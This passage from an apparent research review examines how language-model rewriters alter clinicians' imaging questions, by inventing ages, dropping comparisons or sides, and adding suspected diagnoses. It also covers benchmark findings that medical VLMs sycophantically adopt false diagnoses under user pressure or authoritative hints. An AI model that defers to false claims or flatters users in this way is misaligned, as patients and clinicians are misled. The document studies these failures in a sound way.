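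The expanded requests led to the correct scan 93.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% and 92.1% for two general radiologists. The radiologists had the same records, so the comparison does not measure how much the expanded text helps someone who would otherwise have only the original request.

### Why the results differ

Doctors' requests are short and already use medical terms, while the patients' accounts are long and personal. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters a good deal, since the same models invented measurements less than half as often when they rewrote the clinical version of a case than when they rewrote the patient's version. Even so, 8% of the rewrites of clinical versions contained an invented measurement, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of zero on request forms.

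Short texts are not always safer to rewrite. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a system that rewrites medical web pages as training data for language models. When the researchers checked the rewrites for invented facts, they found that the system could make up a fluent clinical story when the source was thin or noisy. The kind of text the model has to produce may matter more than the length of the source. Singh and colleagues told their models to write in the style of an exam case, which usually opens with the patient's age and often lists vital signs, so a missing age is obvious there but not in a request for a scan.

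The two studies also used different models. Those that rewrote the patients' accounts had at most 24 billion parameters, while the smallest in the request-form study had 27 billion. The request-form study also included GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest models available at release. Stronger models may well invent less, but neither study tested both groups of models on the same texts.

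Much of the difference is probably due to how the researchers looked for errors. Singh and colleagues used software to check all 33,000 rewrites for new ages and measurements, and had a language model list the additions and omissions in a sample. In the request-form study, one radiologist gave each text a single yes/no rating. A reader judging whether a text is clearer could easily miss a phrase like "no known drug allergies", and could even more easily miss an omitted detail, because the definition of "improved" does not mention omissions.

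Hallinan and colleagues found no clinically significant hallucinations either, but they manually reviewed only cases where the system or a general radiologist had disagreed with the reference choice of scan. Based on the published error counts, they reviewed at most 142 of the 608 requests. They would have missed an invented detail that did not affect the choice of scan, and it would not have met their definition of clinically significant anyway.

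In *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models*, Serapio, Chen and colleagues asked 20 radiologists to rate indications for 241 examinations on a five-point scale. Indications written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the top score for factuality in 68% of ratings, and those by the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B in 60%. According to AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?*, a news report on the study, the clinicians' own indications got the top score in 50%. The models had an advantage, since they worked from both the clinician's indication and the patient's ten most recent notes. The radiologists had reservations about many texts that might have passed a yes/no check, though a rating below the top does not prove that a text contains an error.

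A rewrite can also change how certain a statement is without adding any fact. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for containing expressions such as "suggests". Between 24% and 38% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across all their rewriting tasks, most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a report gives chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase presents it as the cause.

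Repeated rewriting made changes in certainty more common. Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which matters for systems that pass a question through several agents. Another language model judged these changes, and people often disagree about such differences. However, the model's judgements matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did. Asking the paraphrasing models to preserve certainty reduced the changes but did not eliminate them.

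A radiologist could reasonably rate an indication as clearer when it sounds more certain. "Postoperative pneumonia" is clearer than "could this be pneumonia?", but it states the clinician's suspicion as a diagnosis.

### What neither study tested

Neither the study of patients' accounts nor the study of request forms included an image. A text-only model has only the account, so a clearer account can help it directly. A VLM also has the image, and better wording cannot make a faint shadow easier to see. An invented fact could do less harm if the VLM relies mainly on the image, or more harm if the fact misleads the model about what the image shows.

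The two studies also provide little evidence on whether rewriting changes a question. In the study of patients' accounts, the question came straight from the exam and was not rewritten. In the study of request forms, the models rewrote the clinical question, but nobody answered both versions to see whether the answers differed. A radiologist had written the forms for the study, so there was no referring clinician to ask whether the new version still matched what they wanted to know.

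Suppose a rewriter turned the surgical doctor's question into "Day 3 after surgery with fever. Pneumonia?" This is shorter and clearer than the original, uses standard terms and states nothing false. A radiologist might well rate it an improvement, even though it leaves out the left base and the comparison with Tuesday.

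## Rewrites that replace, narrow or drop part of the question

A rewriter can change a question without inventing anything, by reversing what "yes" means or leaving out a phrase on which the answer depends. After any such change, the original question and the rewritten prompt have different correct answers for at least some patients.

### Ruling out a disease

Suppose a doctor asks, "Can we rule out a pneumothorax?" because a patient wants to fly home, which is dangerous with air trapped in the chest. The rewriter turns this into "Is pneumothorax present in this chest radiograph?" If the X-ray plainly shows one, the model correctly answers "Yes" to the rewritten question, although the answer to the doctor's question is no. The screen then shows "Yes" under the doctor's question, where it wrongly indicates that the patient can fly.

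A system could reverse the answer before displaying it, but this works only when the image is clear, because ruling out a disease takes more certainty than judging it absent. Suppose a careful reader calls a pneumothorax present if its probability is above 50%, and rules it out only if the probability is below 2%. If a patient's probability is 10%, the answer is "No" both to whether a pneumothorax is present and to whether it is ruled out. If the system reverses the first "No", the doctor reads that the X-ray rules out a pneumothorax, although one in ten such patients has one.

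Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded pairs such as "Is there X?" and "Can X be ruled out?" from PSF-Med, because "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second do not contradict each other. They also excluded answers such as "Yes, there is no pneumothorax", which combine "Yes" with a statement that the finding is absent. If a system displayed only the "Yes" under a question about presence, it would report a pneumothorax even though the VLM's full answer was that there was none.

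Leaving the doctor's negation in the prompt has its own risks. In one breakdown, the answer flipped for 39.4% of paraphrases with negation patterns, compared with 7–10% for every other kind. Some of those flips may be reasonable, since these paraphrases often failed the check that they kept the original meaning. Feature 3818, which makes MedGemma-4B less likely to answer "yes", was inactive for "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" Answering "yes" to that question means there is no pneumothorax, so a bias towards "yes", which causes false alarms on other questions, could lead the model to miss one.

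### Asking about one disease instead of the cause

A rewriter might turn a doctor's question, "What is causing the shadow on the left?", into "Is it pneumonia?" *MEISSA* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a small medical agent of the same name, includes the case of a 70-year-old woman whose X-ray showed a large mass in the left side of her chest. The mass was a teratoma, a tumor that can contain several kinds of tissue. For her, the correct answer to the rewritten question would be no, which would leave the doctor's question unanswered. A rewriter that asked about common chest findings one by one might never reach teratoma.

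A correct "yes" can also mislead. If a tumor blocks an airway and the lung beyond it becomes infected, the patient does have pneumonia, but the doctor who asked for the cause needs to know about the tumor.

An agent can replace a question in this way without rewriting it. Meissa was given X-rays of an 18-year-old with bronchiolitis obliterans, a disease that scars the small airways, and asked for the most likely reason they looked normal. The answer was that this disease does not always show on an X-ray. Meissa instead looked for abnormalities with one image tool after another, until the software stopped it after 25 rounds. It had replaced "Why is nothing visible?" with "What is visible?", and no tool result could answer the original question. Meissa gave no answer, so the failure was at least obvious.

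### Locating something that may not be there

Some agents answer questions about whether a finding is present by calling a tool that locates findings in an image. The agent rewrites "Is there a tension pneumothorax?" as a request to find "tension pneumothorax", and the tool returns the coordinates of a box. If the patient has no tension pneumothorax, the tool's only correct response is to return no box.

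Meissa made this mistake with the woman who had a teratoma. It consulted four tools:

- a VLM, which answered that there was no tension pneumothorax
- a report generator, which described pleural effusion and atelectasis
- a classifier, which gave those two findings moderate probabilities of 0.60 and 0.53
- a locating tool, which returned a box for "tension pneumothorax".

Meissa treated the box as confirmation and concluded that she had a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs.

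Locating tools sometimes return no coordinates, although Chen and colleagues say they return them for any text, whether or not the disease is there. In their own logs, the same tool returned nothing twice on the 18-year-old's X-rays, once when Meissa's query was "fibrosis". A box may therefore be some evidence of disease. How much depends on how often the tool draws one on X-rays without the finding, and the paper does not report that rate.

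Meissa may have learned some of this reliance on the box in training. Its training examples came from a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, whose instructions ranked the tools. For a pneumothorax, the locating tool ranked above the VLM but below the report generator. Meissa never received the ranking, so it could only have learned it from the examples. Following the box over the VLM is consistent with the ranking, but following it over the report is not.

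A tool that outlines regions from a text prompt caused similar errors. Meissa had to say whether a microscope image of fungal threads and spores showed gastrointestinal tissue. The tool marked 121,312 pixels as gastrointestinal tissue, and Meissa answered "Yes" because the area was so large. In another image, the tool marked 5,192 pixels as free air, though there was none. In a third, which did show pinworms, it marked 21,682 pixels as pinworms. Discarding small regions would not have solved the problem, because the false tissue region was more than five times as large as the pinworm region.

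An agent can avoid this problem by first asking whether the finding is present and requesting its location only after a "yes". The first question has to go to a tool that can answer "no".

### Change over time: a worked count

The doctor on the surgical ward asked, "Is the left base any worse than on Tuesday?" Suppose the rewriter drops only the comparison and produces "Is there an opacity at the left lung base?" An opacity is a pale area where the lung should look dark.

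In this invented example, the VLM never misreads an image. Of 1,000 patients whose doctors ask this question, 50 have an opacity that has worsened since the earlier X-ray, 300 have one that has not changed, and 650 have none.

| Patients | Correct answer to the doctor's question | Correct answer to the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with a worsening opacity | Yes | Yes |
| 300 with an unchanged opacity | No | Yes |
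| 650 with no opacity | No | No |

The VLM answers "Yes" for 350 patients. All 350 answers are correct for the prompt it received, but only 50 (14%) are also correct for the question the doctor asked. For the other 300 patients, the doctor reads that the patient is getting worse, and some doctors will order a CT scan or start antibiotics because of an old scar. The VLM's accuracy is 100% when scored against the rewritten prompt but 70% when scored against the doctor's question.

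All 650 "No" answers are correct for both questions, but this depends on how the doctor worded the original. If the doctor had asked whether the left base was any *better*, a patient whose opacity had cleared completely would get "No" when the correct answer was "Yes".

The share of "Yes" answers that are right for the doctor is

w / (w + u),

where w is the number of patients with a worsening opacity and u the number with an unchanged one. If only 10 patients had an unchanged opacity, the share would be 50/60, or 83%. A hospital that tried out the rewriter on young patients with few old scars could therefore get a good result, and then a poor one on a ward for older people.

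Keeping the comparison in the prompt helps only if the VLM receives both images and can compare them. Chen and colleagues tested Meissa on ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 questions about chest X-rays with a category called "comparison". Meissa got 61.5% of the comparison questions right, and GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, got 55.5% without tools. The paper does not define the category, which could cover comparisons between two dates or between the two lungs in one image, so the scores are little guide to how either model would handle a question containing "than on Tuesday".

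### Losing the side or region

If the rewriter also drops "left base", the prompt becomes "Is there an opacity in this chest radiograph?" Suppose 150 of the 650 patients with a clear left base have an opacity elsewhere. The perfect VLM now answers "Yes" for 500 patients, and only 10% of those answers are correct for the doctor's original question.

An agent can fail to check both sides even when its prompt asks about both. Chen and colleagues describe a run by Qwen3-VL-4B, the model from which they built Meissa, on the question "Is this true bilateral Krukenberg?" Krukenberg tumors are cancers that have spread to the ovaries, and "bilateral" means both ovaries have one. The model zoomed in seven times, mostly on the same patch on the left, and ran out of rounds without examining the right side. If it had answered from those views, it would have addressed only one ovary. For a patient with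 a tumor only on the left, it would have answered yes when the correct answer was no.

Image models also differ in how well they tell left from right. Gemini 3 Flash was instructed never to rely on LLaVA-Med for this. Keeping the word "left" in a rewritten prompt helps little if the prompt then goes to a model that is unreliable at telling left from right.

### Narrower terms and missing conditions

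Doctors sometimes use a broad or ambiguous term on purpose, because they do not yet know which condition the patient has. The PSF-Med template always replaces "collapsed lung" with "pneumothorax", which can be the wrong condition. Sadanandan and Behzadan accept "Does this show atelectasis?" and "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" as equivalent. If their dictionary treats "lung collapse" like "collapsed lung", the template would turn these two questions into prompts about different conditions. A patient with atelectasis and no air around the lung should get "Yes" to the doctor's question but gets "No" to the prompt about pneumothorax. The difference affects treatment, since a large pneumothorax may need a chest drain and atelectasis by itself does not.

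Leaving out a condition can also change the answer. Suppose a doctor writes, "She had abdominal surgery yesterday. Is this free air a concern?" and the rewriter sends "Is free air present?" Free air under the diaphragm often means a hole in the gut, but some air normally remains for days after abdominal surgery. If the patient has only the expected amount, the correct answer to the prompt is yes, even though the answer to the doctor's question is no. The omission is hard to spot because "Is free air present?" is a complete and sensible question.

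### What rewriters drop to fit 15 words

ArchEHR-QA 2026, a contest for text-only systems, shows what rewriters leave out when they have little space. In its first task, systems turned a patient's message about a hospital stay into a question of at most 15 words, phrased as a clinician would ask it. The organizers compared the systems' questions for 47 test cases with questions that clinicians had written.

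One patient described a dull, deep chest pain and listed trihexyphenidyl, Thorazine and cocaine. The clinician's question kept the drugs, but the winning system, described in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Hosen, Hussein and colleagues, 2026), left them out and produced "What are the potential causes of the patient's persistent chest pain?" Cocaine can cause a heart attack, so a doctor would want to know about it before anything else.

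Hosen and colleagues partly blame the 15-word limit for the omission, but their system's question has only 11 words, which left room for "after taking cocaine". *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Yurt, Karl and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians' questions averaged between 10 and 11 words, also under the limit. The system seems to have dropped the drugs to make the question more general, perhaps because its instructions encouraged brevity, and not because it ran out of space.

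The scoring did little to discourage such changes. The overall score was the average of four measures. Two reward wording similar to the clinician's, AlignScore estimates whether the rewrite and the clinician's question agree in meaning, and MEDCON measures how many medical concepts they share. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the top five teams.

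| Team | Overall score | AlignScore | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthNLP_Retrievers | 31.2 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| KPSCMI | 30.8 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| OptiMed | 29.9 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| Neural1.5 | 28.9 | 15.2 | 25.6 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 27.1 | 19.7 | 19.8 |

The winner had the lowest MEDCON score of the five but made up for it with wording close to the clinicians'. Hosen and colleagues' own chest pain example contradicts their claim that this high wording score proves the winner shortened questions without losing their meaning.

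The other teams chose what to keep in different ways. Majeedi and colleagues built Neural1.5 with an optimiser that scored each rewrite 60% on meaning, 25% on key medical terms and 15% on the form of the question. A rewrite with full marks for meaning and form but no key terms would score 0.75, while one with every key term, full marks for form and half marks for meaning would score 0.70. The optimiser would therefore select the first, unless the language model that judged meaning lowered its score for the missing terms. The heavy weight on meaning did not clearly help, since Neural1.5 had the lowest AlignScore of the five.

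Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had two language models write candidate rewrites and chose the one that best matched the patterns of clinicians' questions in the 20 practice cases. This favors rewrites that sound like a typical clinical question. A rewrite that keeps an unusual detail, such as three drug names, may match those patterns less well.

Adding more rules did not reliably protect details. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* reports that when prompts combined several rules, such as requirements to include medicines and body parts, the model sometimes failed to follow some of them or left out key terms. Instructions to copy the patient's words kept the wording too closely, including its errors. One result began, "Why is he not eatin feeling weak and shakey loosin weight". The sentence is clumsy, but a doctor could still recognize the symptoms.

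Some systems enforced the limit mechanically. The winning system cut off everything after the fifteenth word. Suppose a rewriter with the same rule produced this faithful version of the surgical doctor's question: "In this patient with fever after surgery, is there an opacity at the left base that was not there on Tuesday?" The cut would fall after "base", leaving a grammatical question about whether there is an opacity now, with no sign that the comparison is missing. One of the models that Yurt and colleagues tried often went far over the limit, and they tested having a second model revise its output. This avoids cutting at a fixed word, but the second model could also drop something.

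Short questions have advantages. Hosen and colleagues searched patients' records for relevant sentences, once with the patient's full message and once with the short clinical question. With the short question, the share of retrieved sentences that were relevant rose from 50.6% to 61.4%, but the share of relevant sentences that the search found fell from 74.4% to 64.5%. Hosen and colleagues present this as a better balance, which is fair if irrelevant sentences are the main problem. But a doctor who needs the one sentence about cocaine could be worse off, because the search misses about another tenth of the relevant sentences.

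### What required fields leave out

A form forces similar choices, even if each field can hold any amount of text. *PICOs-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-only system that searches medical guidelines to answer questions from a Chinese health forum. A language model expands the question into professional language, then extracts the four PICO elements. The search uses only these elements, so anything that fits none of them doesn't affect which guidelines the system finds. The model that writes the answer still receives the expanded question, which limits the loss.

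Their sample instructions ask for the patient, intervention and outcome but not the comparison. In the example, a parent writes about a two-month-old who has been in hospital with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The model put the comparison, whether the baby should stay in hospital or go home, in the intervention field. Information that has no field of its own can therefore be kept only if the model puts it in another field.

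Sun and colleagues also tested their system without the comparison field. A language model judged that 84.8% of the system's answers contained the content of the answer the forum user had chosen as best when all four fields were used, and 82.6% when the comparison field was left out. If both figures come from the same 500 questions, the difference is about 11 answers.

The field probably barely changed the average score because few forum users ask for a comparison. For those who do, it may hold the most important part of the question. If a developer removed every field that had so little effect on the average, this one would go too, and the loss would fall almost entirely on those users.

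## Rewrites that add facts, assumptions or hints

Rewriting a question to fit a form removes any details the form has no field for, but it can also add details to fill empty fields. For example, if the form has a field for a suspected diagnosis and the doctor named none, the rewriter may supply one.

Suppose a doctor types "Fever, ?pneumonia", where the question mark means that pneumonia is suspected. A rewriter could turn this into "Patient with pneumonia; describe its extent." The new prompt states the suspicion as a fact, and the request for an extent presupposes, or takes for granted, that there is pneumonia to describe.

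An otherwise careful rewrite can also add information. The surgical doctor's question could become "Day 3 after surgery, fever, suspected pneumonia. Is the left base worse than on Tuesday?" This keeps the side, the comparison and the history, but adds a suspicion of pneumonia that the doctor never mentioned. Some additions look like routine detail, such as the ages that models made up when they restated patients' accounts.

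### A hint about one finding

Roschewitz and colleagues measured how much one added sentence can change a report. They sampled 1,000 chest CT studies and picked one finding at random from each radiologist's report. They ran each request with a correct hint, with a false hint and with no hint. For a scan without calcified arteries, the request with the false hint ended, "Hint: I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification."

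They tested CT-Chat, a VLM, and RadAgent, the agent that uses CT-Chat as one of its tools. Their measure of robustness was

R = (findings correct both without a hint and with a false one) / (findings correct without a hint).

When given a false hint, CT-Chat kept 58.9% of its originally correct predictions and RadAgent kept 83.7%. RadAgent's language model runs with some randomness, so a few of its predictions might have changed on a second run even without a hint.

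Roschewitz and colleagues attribute RadAgent's advantage to its tools, whose results can contradict the hint. This is plausible because some tools never receive the hint. The disease classifier, for example, takes only the scan.

They also checked whether each system acknowledged the hint in cases where the hint had changed its prediction to match. CT-Chat's reports never did, while RadAgent did in 37.0% of these cases. The researchers treat 37.0% as an upper limit because the language model that labeled the acknowledgements made some errors. The comparison also favors RadAgent because an acknowledgement in its log counted even if its final report did not repeat it.

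### From a researcher's hint to a rewriter's addition

Researchers wrote these hints without using a rewriter. The results are still relevant because the text a VLM receives doesn't show whether the doctor or the rewriter wrote a sentence. However, a rewriter's additions would have no label such as "Hint: I think", which might make them more persuasive. They would also often be true, whereas the researchers made half of their hints false on purpose.

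An invented example shows how these factors combine. Of 100 patients with a fever, 40 have pneumonia. With a plain question, the VLM finds 32 of the 40 and wrongly reports pneumonia in 6 of the other 60. The rewriter then adds "patient with pneumonia" to every prompt. Suppose this overturns the VLM's correct "No" answers at CT-Chat's rate of 41.1% and leads the VLM to find 4 of the 8 pneumonias it had missed.

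| | Plain question | With "patient with pneumonia" added |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonias found, out of 40 | 32 | 36 |
| False alarms, out of 60 | 6 | 28 |
| Correct answers, out of 100 | 86 | 68 |
| Share of "Yes" answers that are right | 84% | 56% |

Many of the "Yes" answers only repeat what the rewriter added to the prompt, but a doctor who suspected pneumonia would take a "Yes" as independent confirmation from the image.

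### False statements in clinical text

The closest test of this with recent models is *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), a set of 240 chest X-ray cases. A radiologist rewrote the text that accompanied each X-ray so that it pointed to a wrong finding, but kept details such as the side and severity. Ten VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then chose one of 12 labels for each image. The researchers counted how often the text changed an answer that had been correct with the image alone.

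| Text added to the X-ray | Correct answers changed by genuine text | Correct answers changed by misleading text | Share of the misleading-text changes that matched the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |

Genuine reasons for the scan also changed 31.3% of correct answers, so much of the 45.6% may be general instability. The models did poorly from the image alone, getting between 8.3% and 35.8% of answers right, compared with about 8.3% for guessing. Some of their correct answers were probably guesses that any extra text could have changed. With a misleading reason for the scan, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy fell only from 30.4% to 27.9%, because some wrong answers also became right.

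However, its accuracy fell to 10.8% with a misleading preliminary note. A false draft finding therefore seems to reduce accuracy much more than a false reason for the scan. "Patient with pneumonia; describe its extent" is arguably closer to a draft finding.

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, offer some evidence on what happens when a suspicion becomes a firmer statement. They gave five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3, 200 diagnostic cases, half with an image and half with text only. One version of each case said the finding "is thought to be associated with" a wrong diagnosis. Another said a specialist had stated that the finding was consistent with that diagnosis.

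The odds that a model's answer would follow the wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high with the specialist's statement as with the tentative one. For example, if 30% of answers followed the wrong diagnosis in the tentative version, about 56% would do so in the specialist version. The specialist version adds authority as well as certainty, so the study cannot separate their effects. In that version, the models' confidence scores did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so they did not help identify the errors.

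The strongest models of late 2026 also report abnormalities that are not there. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tested three of them on clinical photographs, including 40 that mostly showed normal findings or harmless variations. GPT-6 Astra raised false alarms on 37.5% of these 40, Gemini 4 Argon on 35% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 25%. Adding an X-ray that did not match the photograph generally increased the false alarms. The misleading addition was an image, so the result does not show how these models respond to a false sentence.

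### Why some agreement rates are higher

Other studies report that medical VLMs agree with users even more often, but their designs make the figures a poor guide to the effects of rewriters. In *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), simulated patients, students and doctors suggested wrong diagnoses for 2,122 images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the suggested diagnosis in 45.98% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 59.15%, and two of the four specialized medical models in over 95%. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked well in trial runs, and they counted cases in which the model might have chosen the wrong diagnosis without the suggestion.

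Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, found that social pressure changed 55.2% of correct answers on average. They built the test from questions on which models had already given in.

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest average, 80.1%, for four small open models. In its test, a user contradicted each correct answer up to ten times, sometimes with a forged prescription attached. A rewriter, by contrast, adds its claim once, before the VLM answers.

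In their study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the forged prescription while still giving the correct answer in 385 conversations, but later switched to the wrong answer in 77% of them. In some replies, a model dismissed the prescription but still gave the answer it suggested. If a VLM says that the history does not settle the matter, that is therefore weak evidence that its answer came from the image.

A model that rarely invents findings may still accept false ones stated by someone else. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six small VLMs on 1,151 cases. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best hallucination score but never kept its correct answer through all three kinds of pressure tested. Six models are too few to establish a general trade-off between resisting hallucination and resisting pressure, but developers should test for each separately.

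Telling the VLM to trust the image does not seem to be enough. Restrepo and colleagues found no meaningful change when their prompt told models to prioritize the image over the text, and Lee and colleagues found the same when they told GPT-5.5 that the image was the primary evidence. An instruction to prefer the image *when the text disagrees with it* worked better. A misleading preliminary note changed 76.7% of answers without this instruction and 41.1% with it, though the test included only 73 cases.

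A rewriter can also remove hints. Xu and colleagues had models first summarize the objective medical facts, leaving out pressure and opinion, and then answer. GPT-4o resisted pressure in 69.4% of cases when it summarized first, compared with 57.1% when the researchers assigned it a role instead. MedDR, a medical model, did worse with the summary (34.7%) than with the role (57.8%). Such a filter might also delete the doctor's question along with the opinion, unless it treats "?pneumonia" as part of the question.

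### Questions that take the finding for granted

A presupposition can be harder to reject than a stated claim because the requested answer format may leave no room to reject it. Suppose the rewriter turns the surgical doctor's question into "Is the pneumonia at the left base larger than on Tuesday?" and asks for a one-word answer. If the patient has no pneumonia, "No" is a better answer than "Yes", but the doctor may conclude from it that the patient has a stable pneumonia.

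Tests of this problem need a different scoring rule. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about objects in ordinary scenes, counts a bare yes or no as wrong when the question assumes something that is not there. The model must reject the assumption or decline to choose. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier medical version. A language model wrote questions with confident but false assumptions about, for example, the size or location of a finding, and ideal answers that corrected them.

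Even a neutral question names a finding, which alone may influence the answer. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) points out that a model can answer correctly on an ordinary test by relying on the finding named in the question. A rewriter that names a disease the doctor did not may therefore make a "Yes" more likely without stating anything false.

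### When extra context helps

Added text can also help a model read an image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older models on 180 images, each with and without the patient's age, sex and main complaint. These true details raised diagnostic accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% and reduced the share of answers with made-up findings from 81.4% to 67.4%. A rewriter that fetched such details from the patient's record could bring a similar benefit to doctors who have no time to type them.

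The gain does not prove that the models interpreted the images better. Their explanations often relied on the symptoms or the patient's age without mentioning anything in the image, and some diagnoses changed from correct to incorrect.

Accurate details can also mislead models. In *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, four patients with bone tumors had histories that mentioned an injury, and models almost always ranked a fracture or another injury as the most likely diagnosis. One of these patients was a 15-year-old with a bone cancer that had caused a fracture, and his MRI showed a mass almost 13 centimetres long.

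Fetching more of the record than the question needs can also reduce a model's accuracy, though stronger models seem to lose little. Restrepo and colleagues added as many as five earlier reports, mostly about other parts of the body, all designed to suggest the opposite of the correct answer. With five reports, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5, but only from 0.86 to 0.84 for GPT-5.

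### Explaining the disease to the model

A rewriter can also add general knowledge. *Prompting Medical Large Vision-Language Models to Diagnose Pathologies by Visual Question Answering* (Guo and Terzopoulos, 2025) describes an early proposal of this kind, from 2024. Guo and Terzopoulos asked LLaVA-Med whether chest X-rays showed certain findings, and added an explanation of what each finding is and how it looks. In a further version, they trained a small image classifier for each finding. When the classifier's result was negative, they also stated in the prompt that "another agent" considered the finding unlikely.

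Both additions reportedly improved F1 for most findings. But the results for 668 X-rays from one dataset look less impressive when compared with answering "Yes" every time, a score that can be calculated from the number of positive cases, or with using the classifier alone.

| Method | F1, atelectasis | F1, enlarged heart | F1, pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 36.5 | 23.0 | 30.7 |
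| With explanation | 41.0 | 40.0 | 29.9 |
| Always "Yes" | 42.1 | 41.5 | 30.5 |
| With explanation and classifier's verdict | 42.8 | 51.5 | 38.8 |
| Classifier alone | 59.2 | 50.6 | 52.7 |

The explanation mostly made LLaVA-Med answer "Yes" more often. Judging from the published scores, its "Yes" answers for atelectasis rose from about 39% of X-rays to 92%, although only 27% of the X-rays showed the finding. A long description of a disease may work as a hint that the disease is present, even if every sentence in it is true.

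The classifier's prediction was more useful because it contained information about the particular X-ray. For edema (fluid in the lungs), it reduced LLaVA-Med's false alarms from 410 to 88, but the share of cases LLaVA-Med found also fell, from 76.5% to 50.6%. For atelectasis and pleural effusion, the classifier alone did much better than LLaVA-Med did with the classifier's prediction.

### A test for additions

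These results suggest a simple test. For anything in the rewritten prompt that the doctor did not write, a reviewer can ask whether it comes from the patient's record or another identifiable source, is general medical knowledge, or is a claim about this patient that nobody made. Applied to possible additions to the surgical question, the test gives these results:

| Added text | Origin | What to do with it |
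|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday's report describes a small left effusion" | The patient's record | Keep it, with its date and source |
| "Pneumonia usually appears as a whiter area" | General medical knowledge | Keep it only if tests show that it improves the answers |
| "68-year-old", when no source gives an age | Nobody | Leave the age blank |
| "Patient with pneumonia" | Nobody | Remove it |
| "Describe its extent" | Nobody, since it assumes a pneumonia | Remove it |

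The reviewer can tell general knowledge from a claim about the patient by asking whether the text would still be true in another patient's prompt. "Pneumonia usually appears as a whiter area" would be, but "68-year-old" might not.

A rewrite that changes the doctor's level of certainty changes the content. If the doctor wrote "?pneumonia", then "suspected pneumonia" keeps the meaning, but "pneumonia" states as fact something the doctor only suspected. A rewrite needs no further source for details that follow directly from what the doctor wrote, such as "postoperative" for "Day 3 after surgery".

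General knowledge is the hardest category to judge, because the choice of facts can be a hint. "Fever after surgery can be a sign of pneumonia" is true for any patient, but a rewriter that adds only this sentence points the VLM toward one disease among several.

Content from a real source can still be wrong or misleading, as the bone tumor cases show, but the doctor can check it against that source, which is impossible for a claim the rewriter made up. Guo and Terzopoulos chose the probability in the prompt by hand, such as 0.1, instead of passing on the classifier's own, so only the negative verdict had a source.

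## Testing whether the rewritten question is still the same question

Developers usually judge a rewriter by whether the VLM's answers improve. The result depends on whether the answer key is for the rewritten prompt or the doctor's original question. In the earlier count of patients with an opacity at the left base, the same faultless VLM scored 100% against the rewritten prompt and 70% against the doctor's question.

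A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how many of the reference answers are "yes". When saillab tested newer models on difficult questions about X-rays from Vietnam, the reference answer to every question was "yes". GPT-5-mini answered "yes" to 4.2% of the 500 questions, so its accuracy was 4.2%. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. On the US images, where 59% of the reference answers were "yes", GPT-5-mini was right 68% of the time.

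Even marking answers against the original question misses drift when the original and rewritten questions have the same answer, so researchers also need to compare the two questions directly. Of the several methods for doing this, those that take the least effort are the least reliable.

### Counting shared words

The simplest method divides the number of distinct words that two sentences share by the total number of distinct words across the two. The result ranges from 0, when they share no words, to 1, when they contain the same set of words.

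| Compared with "Is there a pneumothorax on the left" | Shared words | Distinct words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a pneumothorax on the right" | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| "Does this film show a collapsed left lung" | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |

The scores rank the two rewrites in the wrong order. Changing "left" to "right" reverses the answer for any patient with a pneumothorax on only one side. The other rewrite asks the same question as the original, if the doctor uses "collapsed lung" to mean a pneumothorax, but shares only the words "a" and "left" with it. No cutoff can fix this, because any cutoff low enough to accept the faithful version also accepts the one about the wrong lung.

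Word overlap also ignores word order. "Was the shadow there before surgery but not after" and "Was the shadow there after surgery but not before" score a perfect 1.

The measure is more useful for checking that paraphrases differ enough to be worth testing. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword medical exam questions. The model had to try again if two rewordings of a question scored above 0.92 on a similar measure, which uses three-part sequences instead of single words.

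### Comparing embeddings

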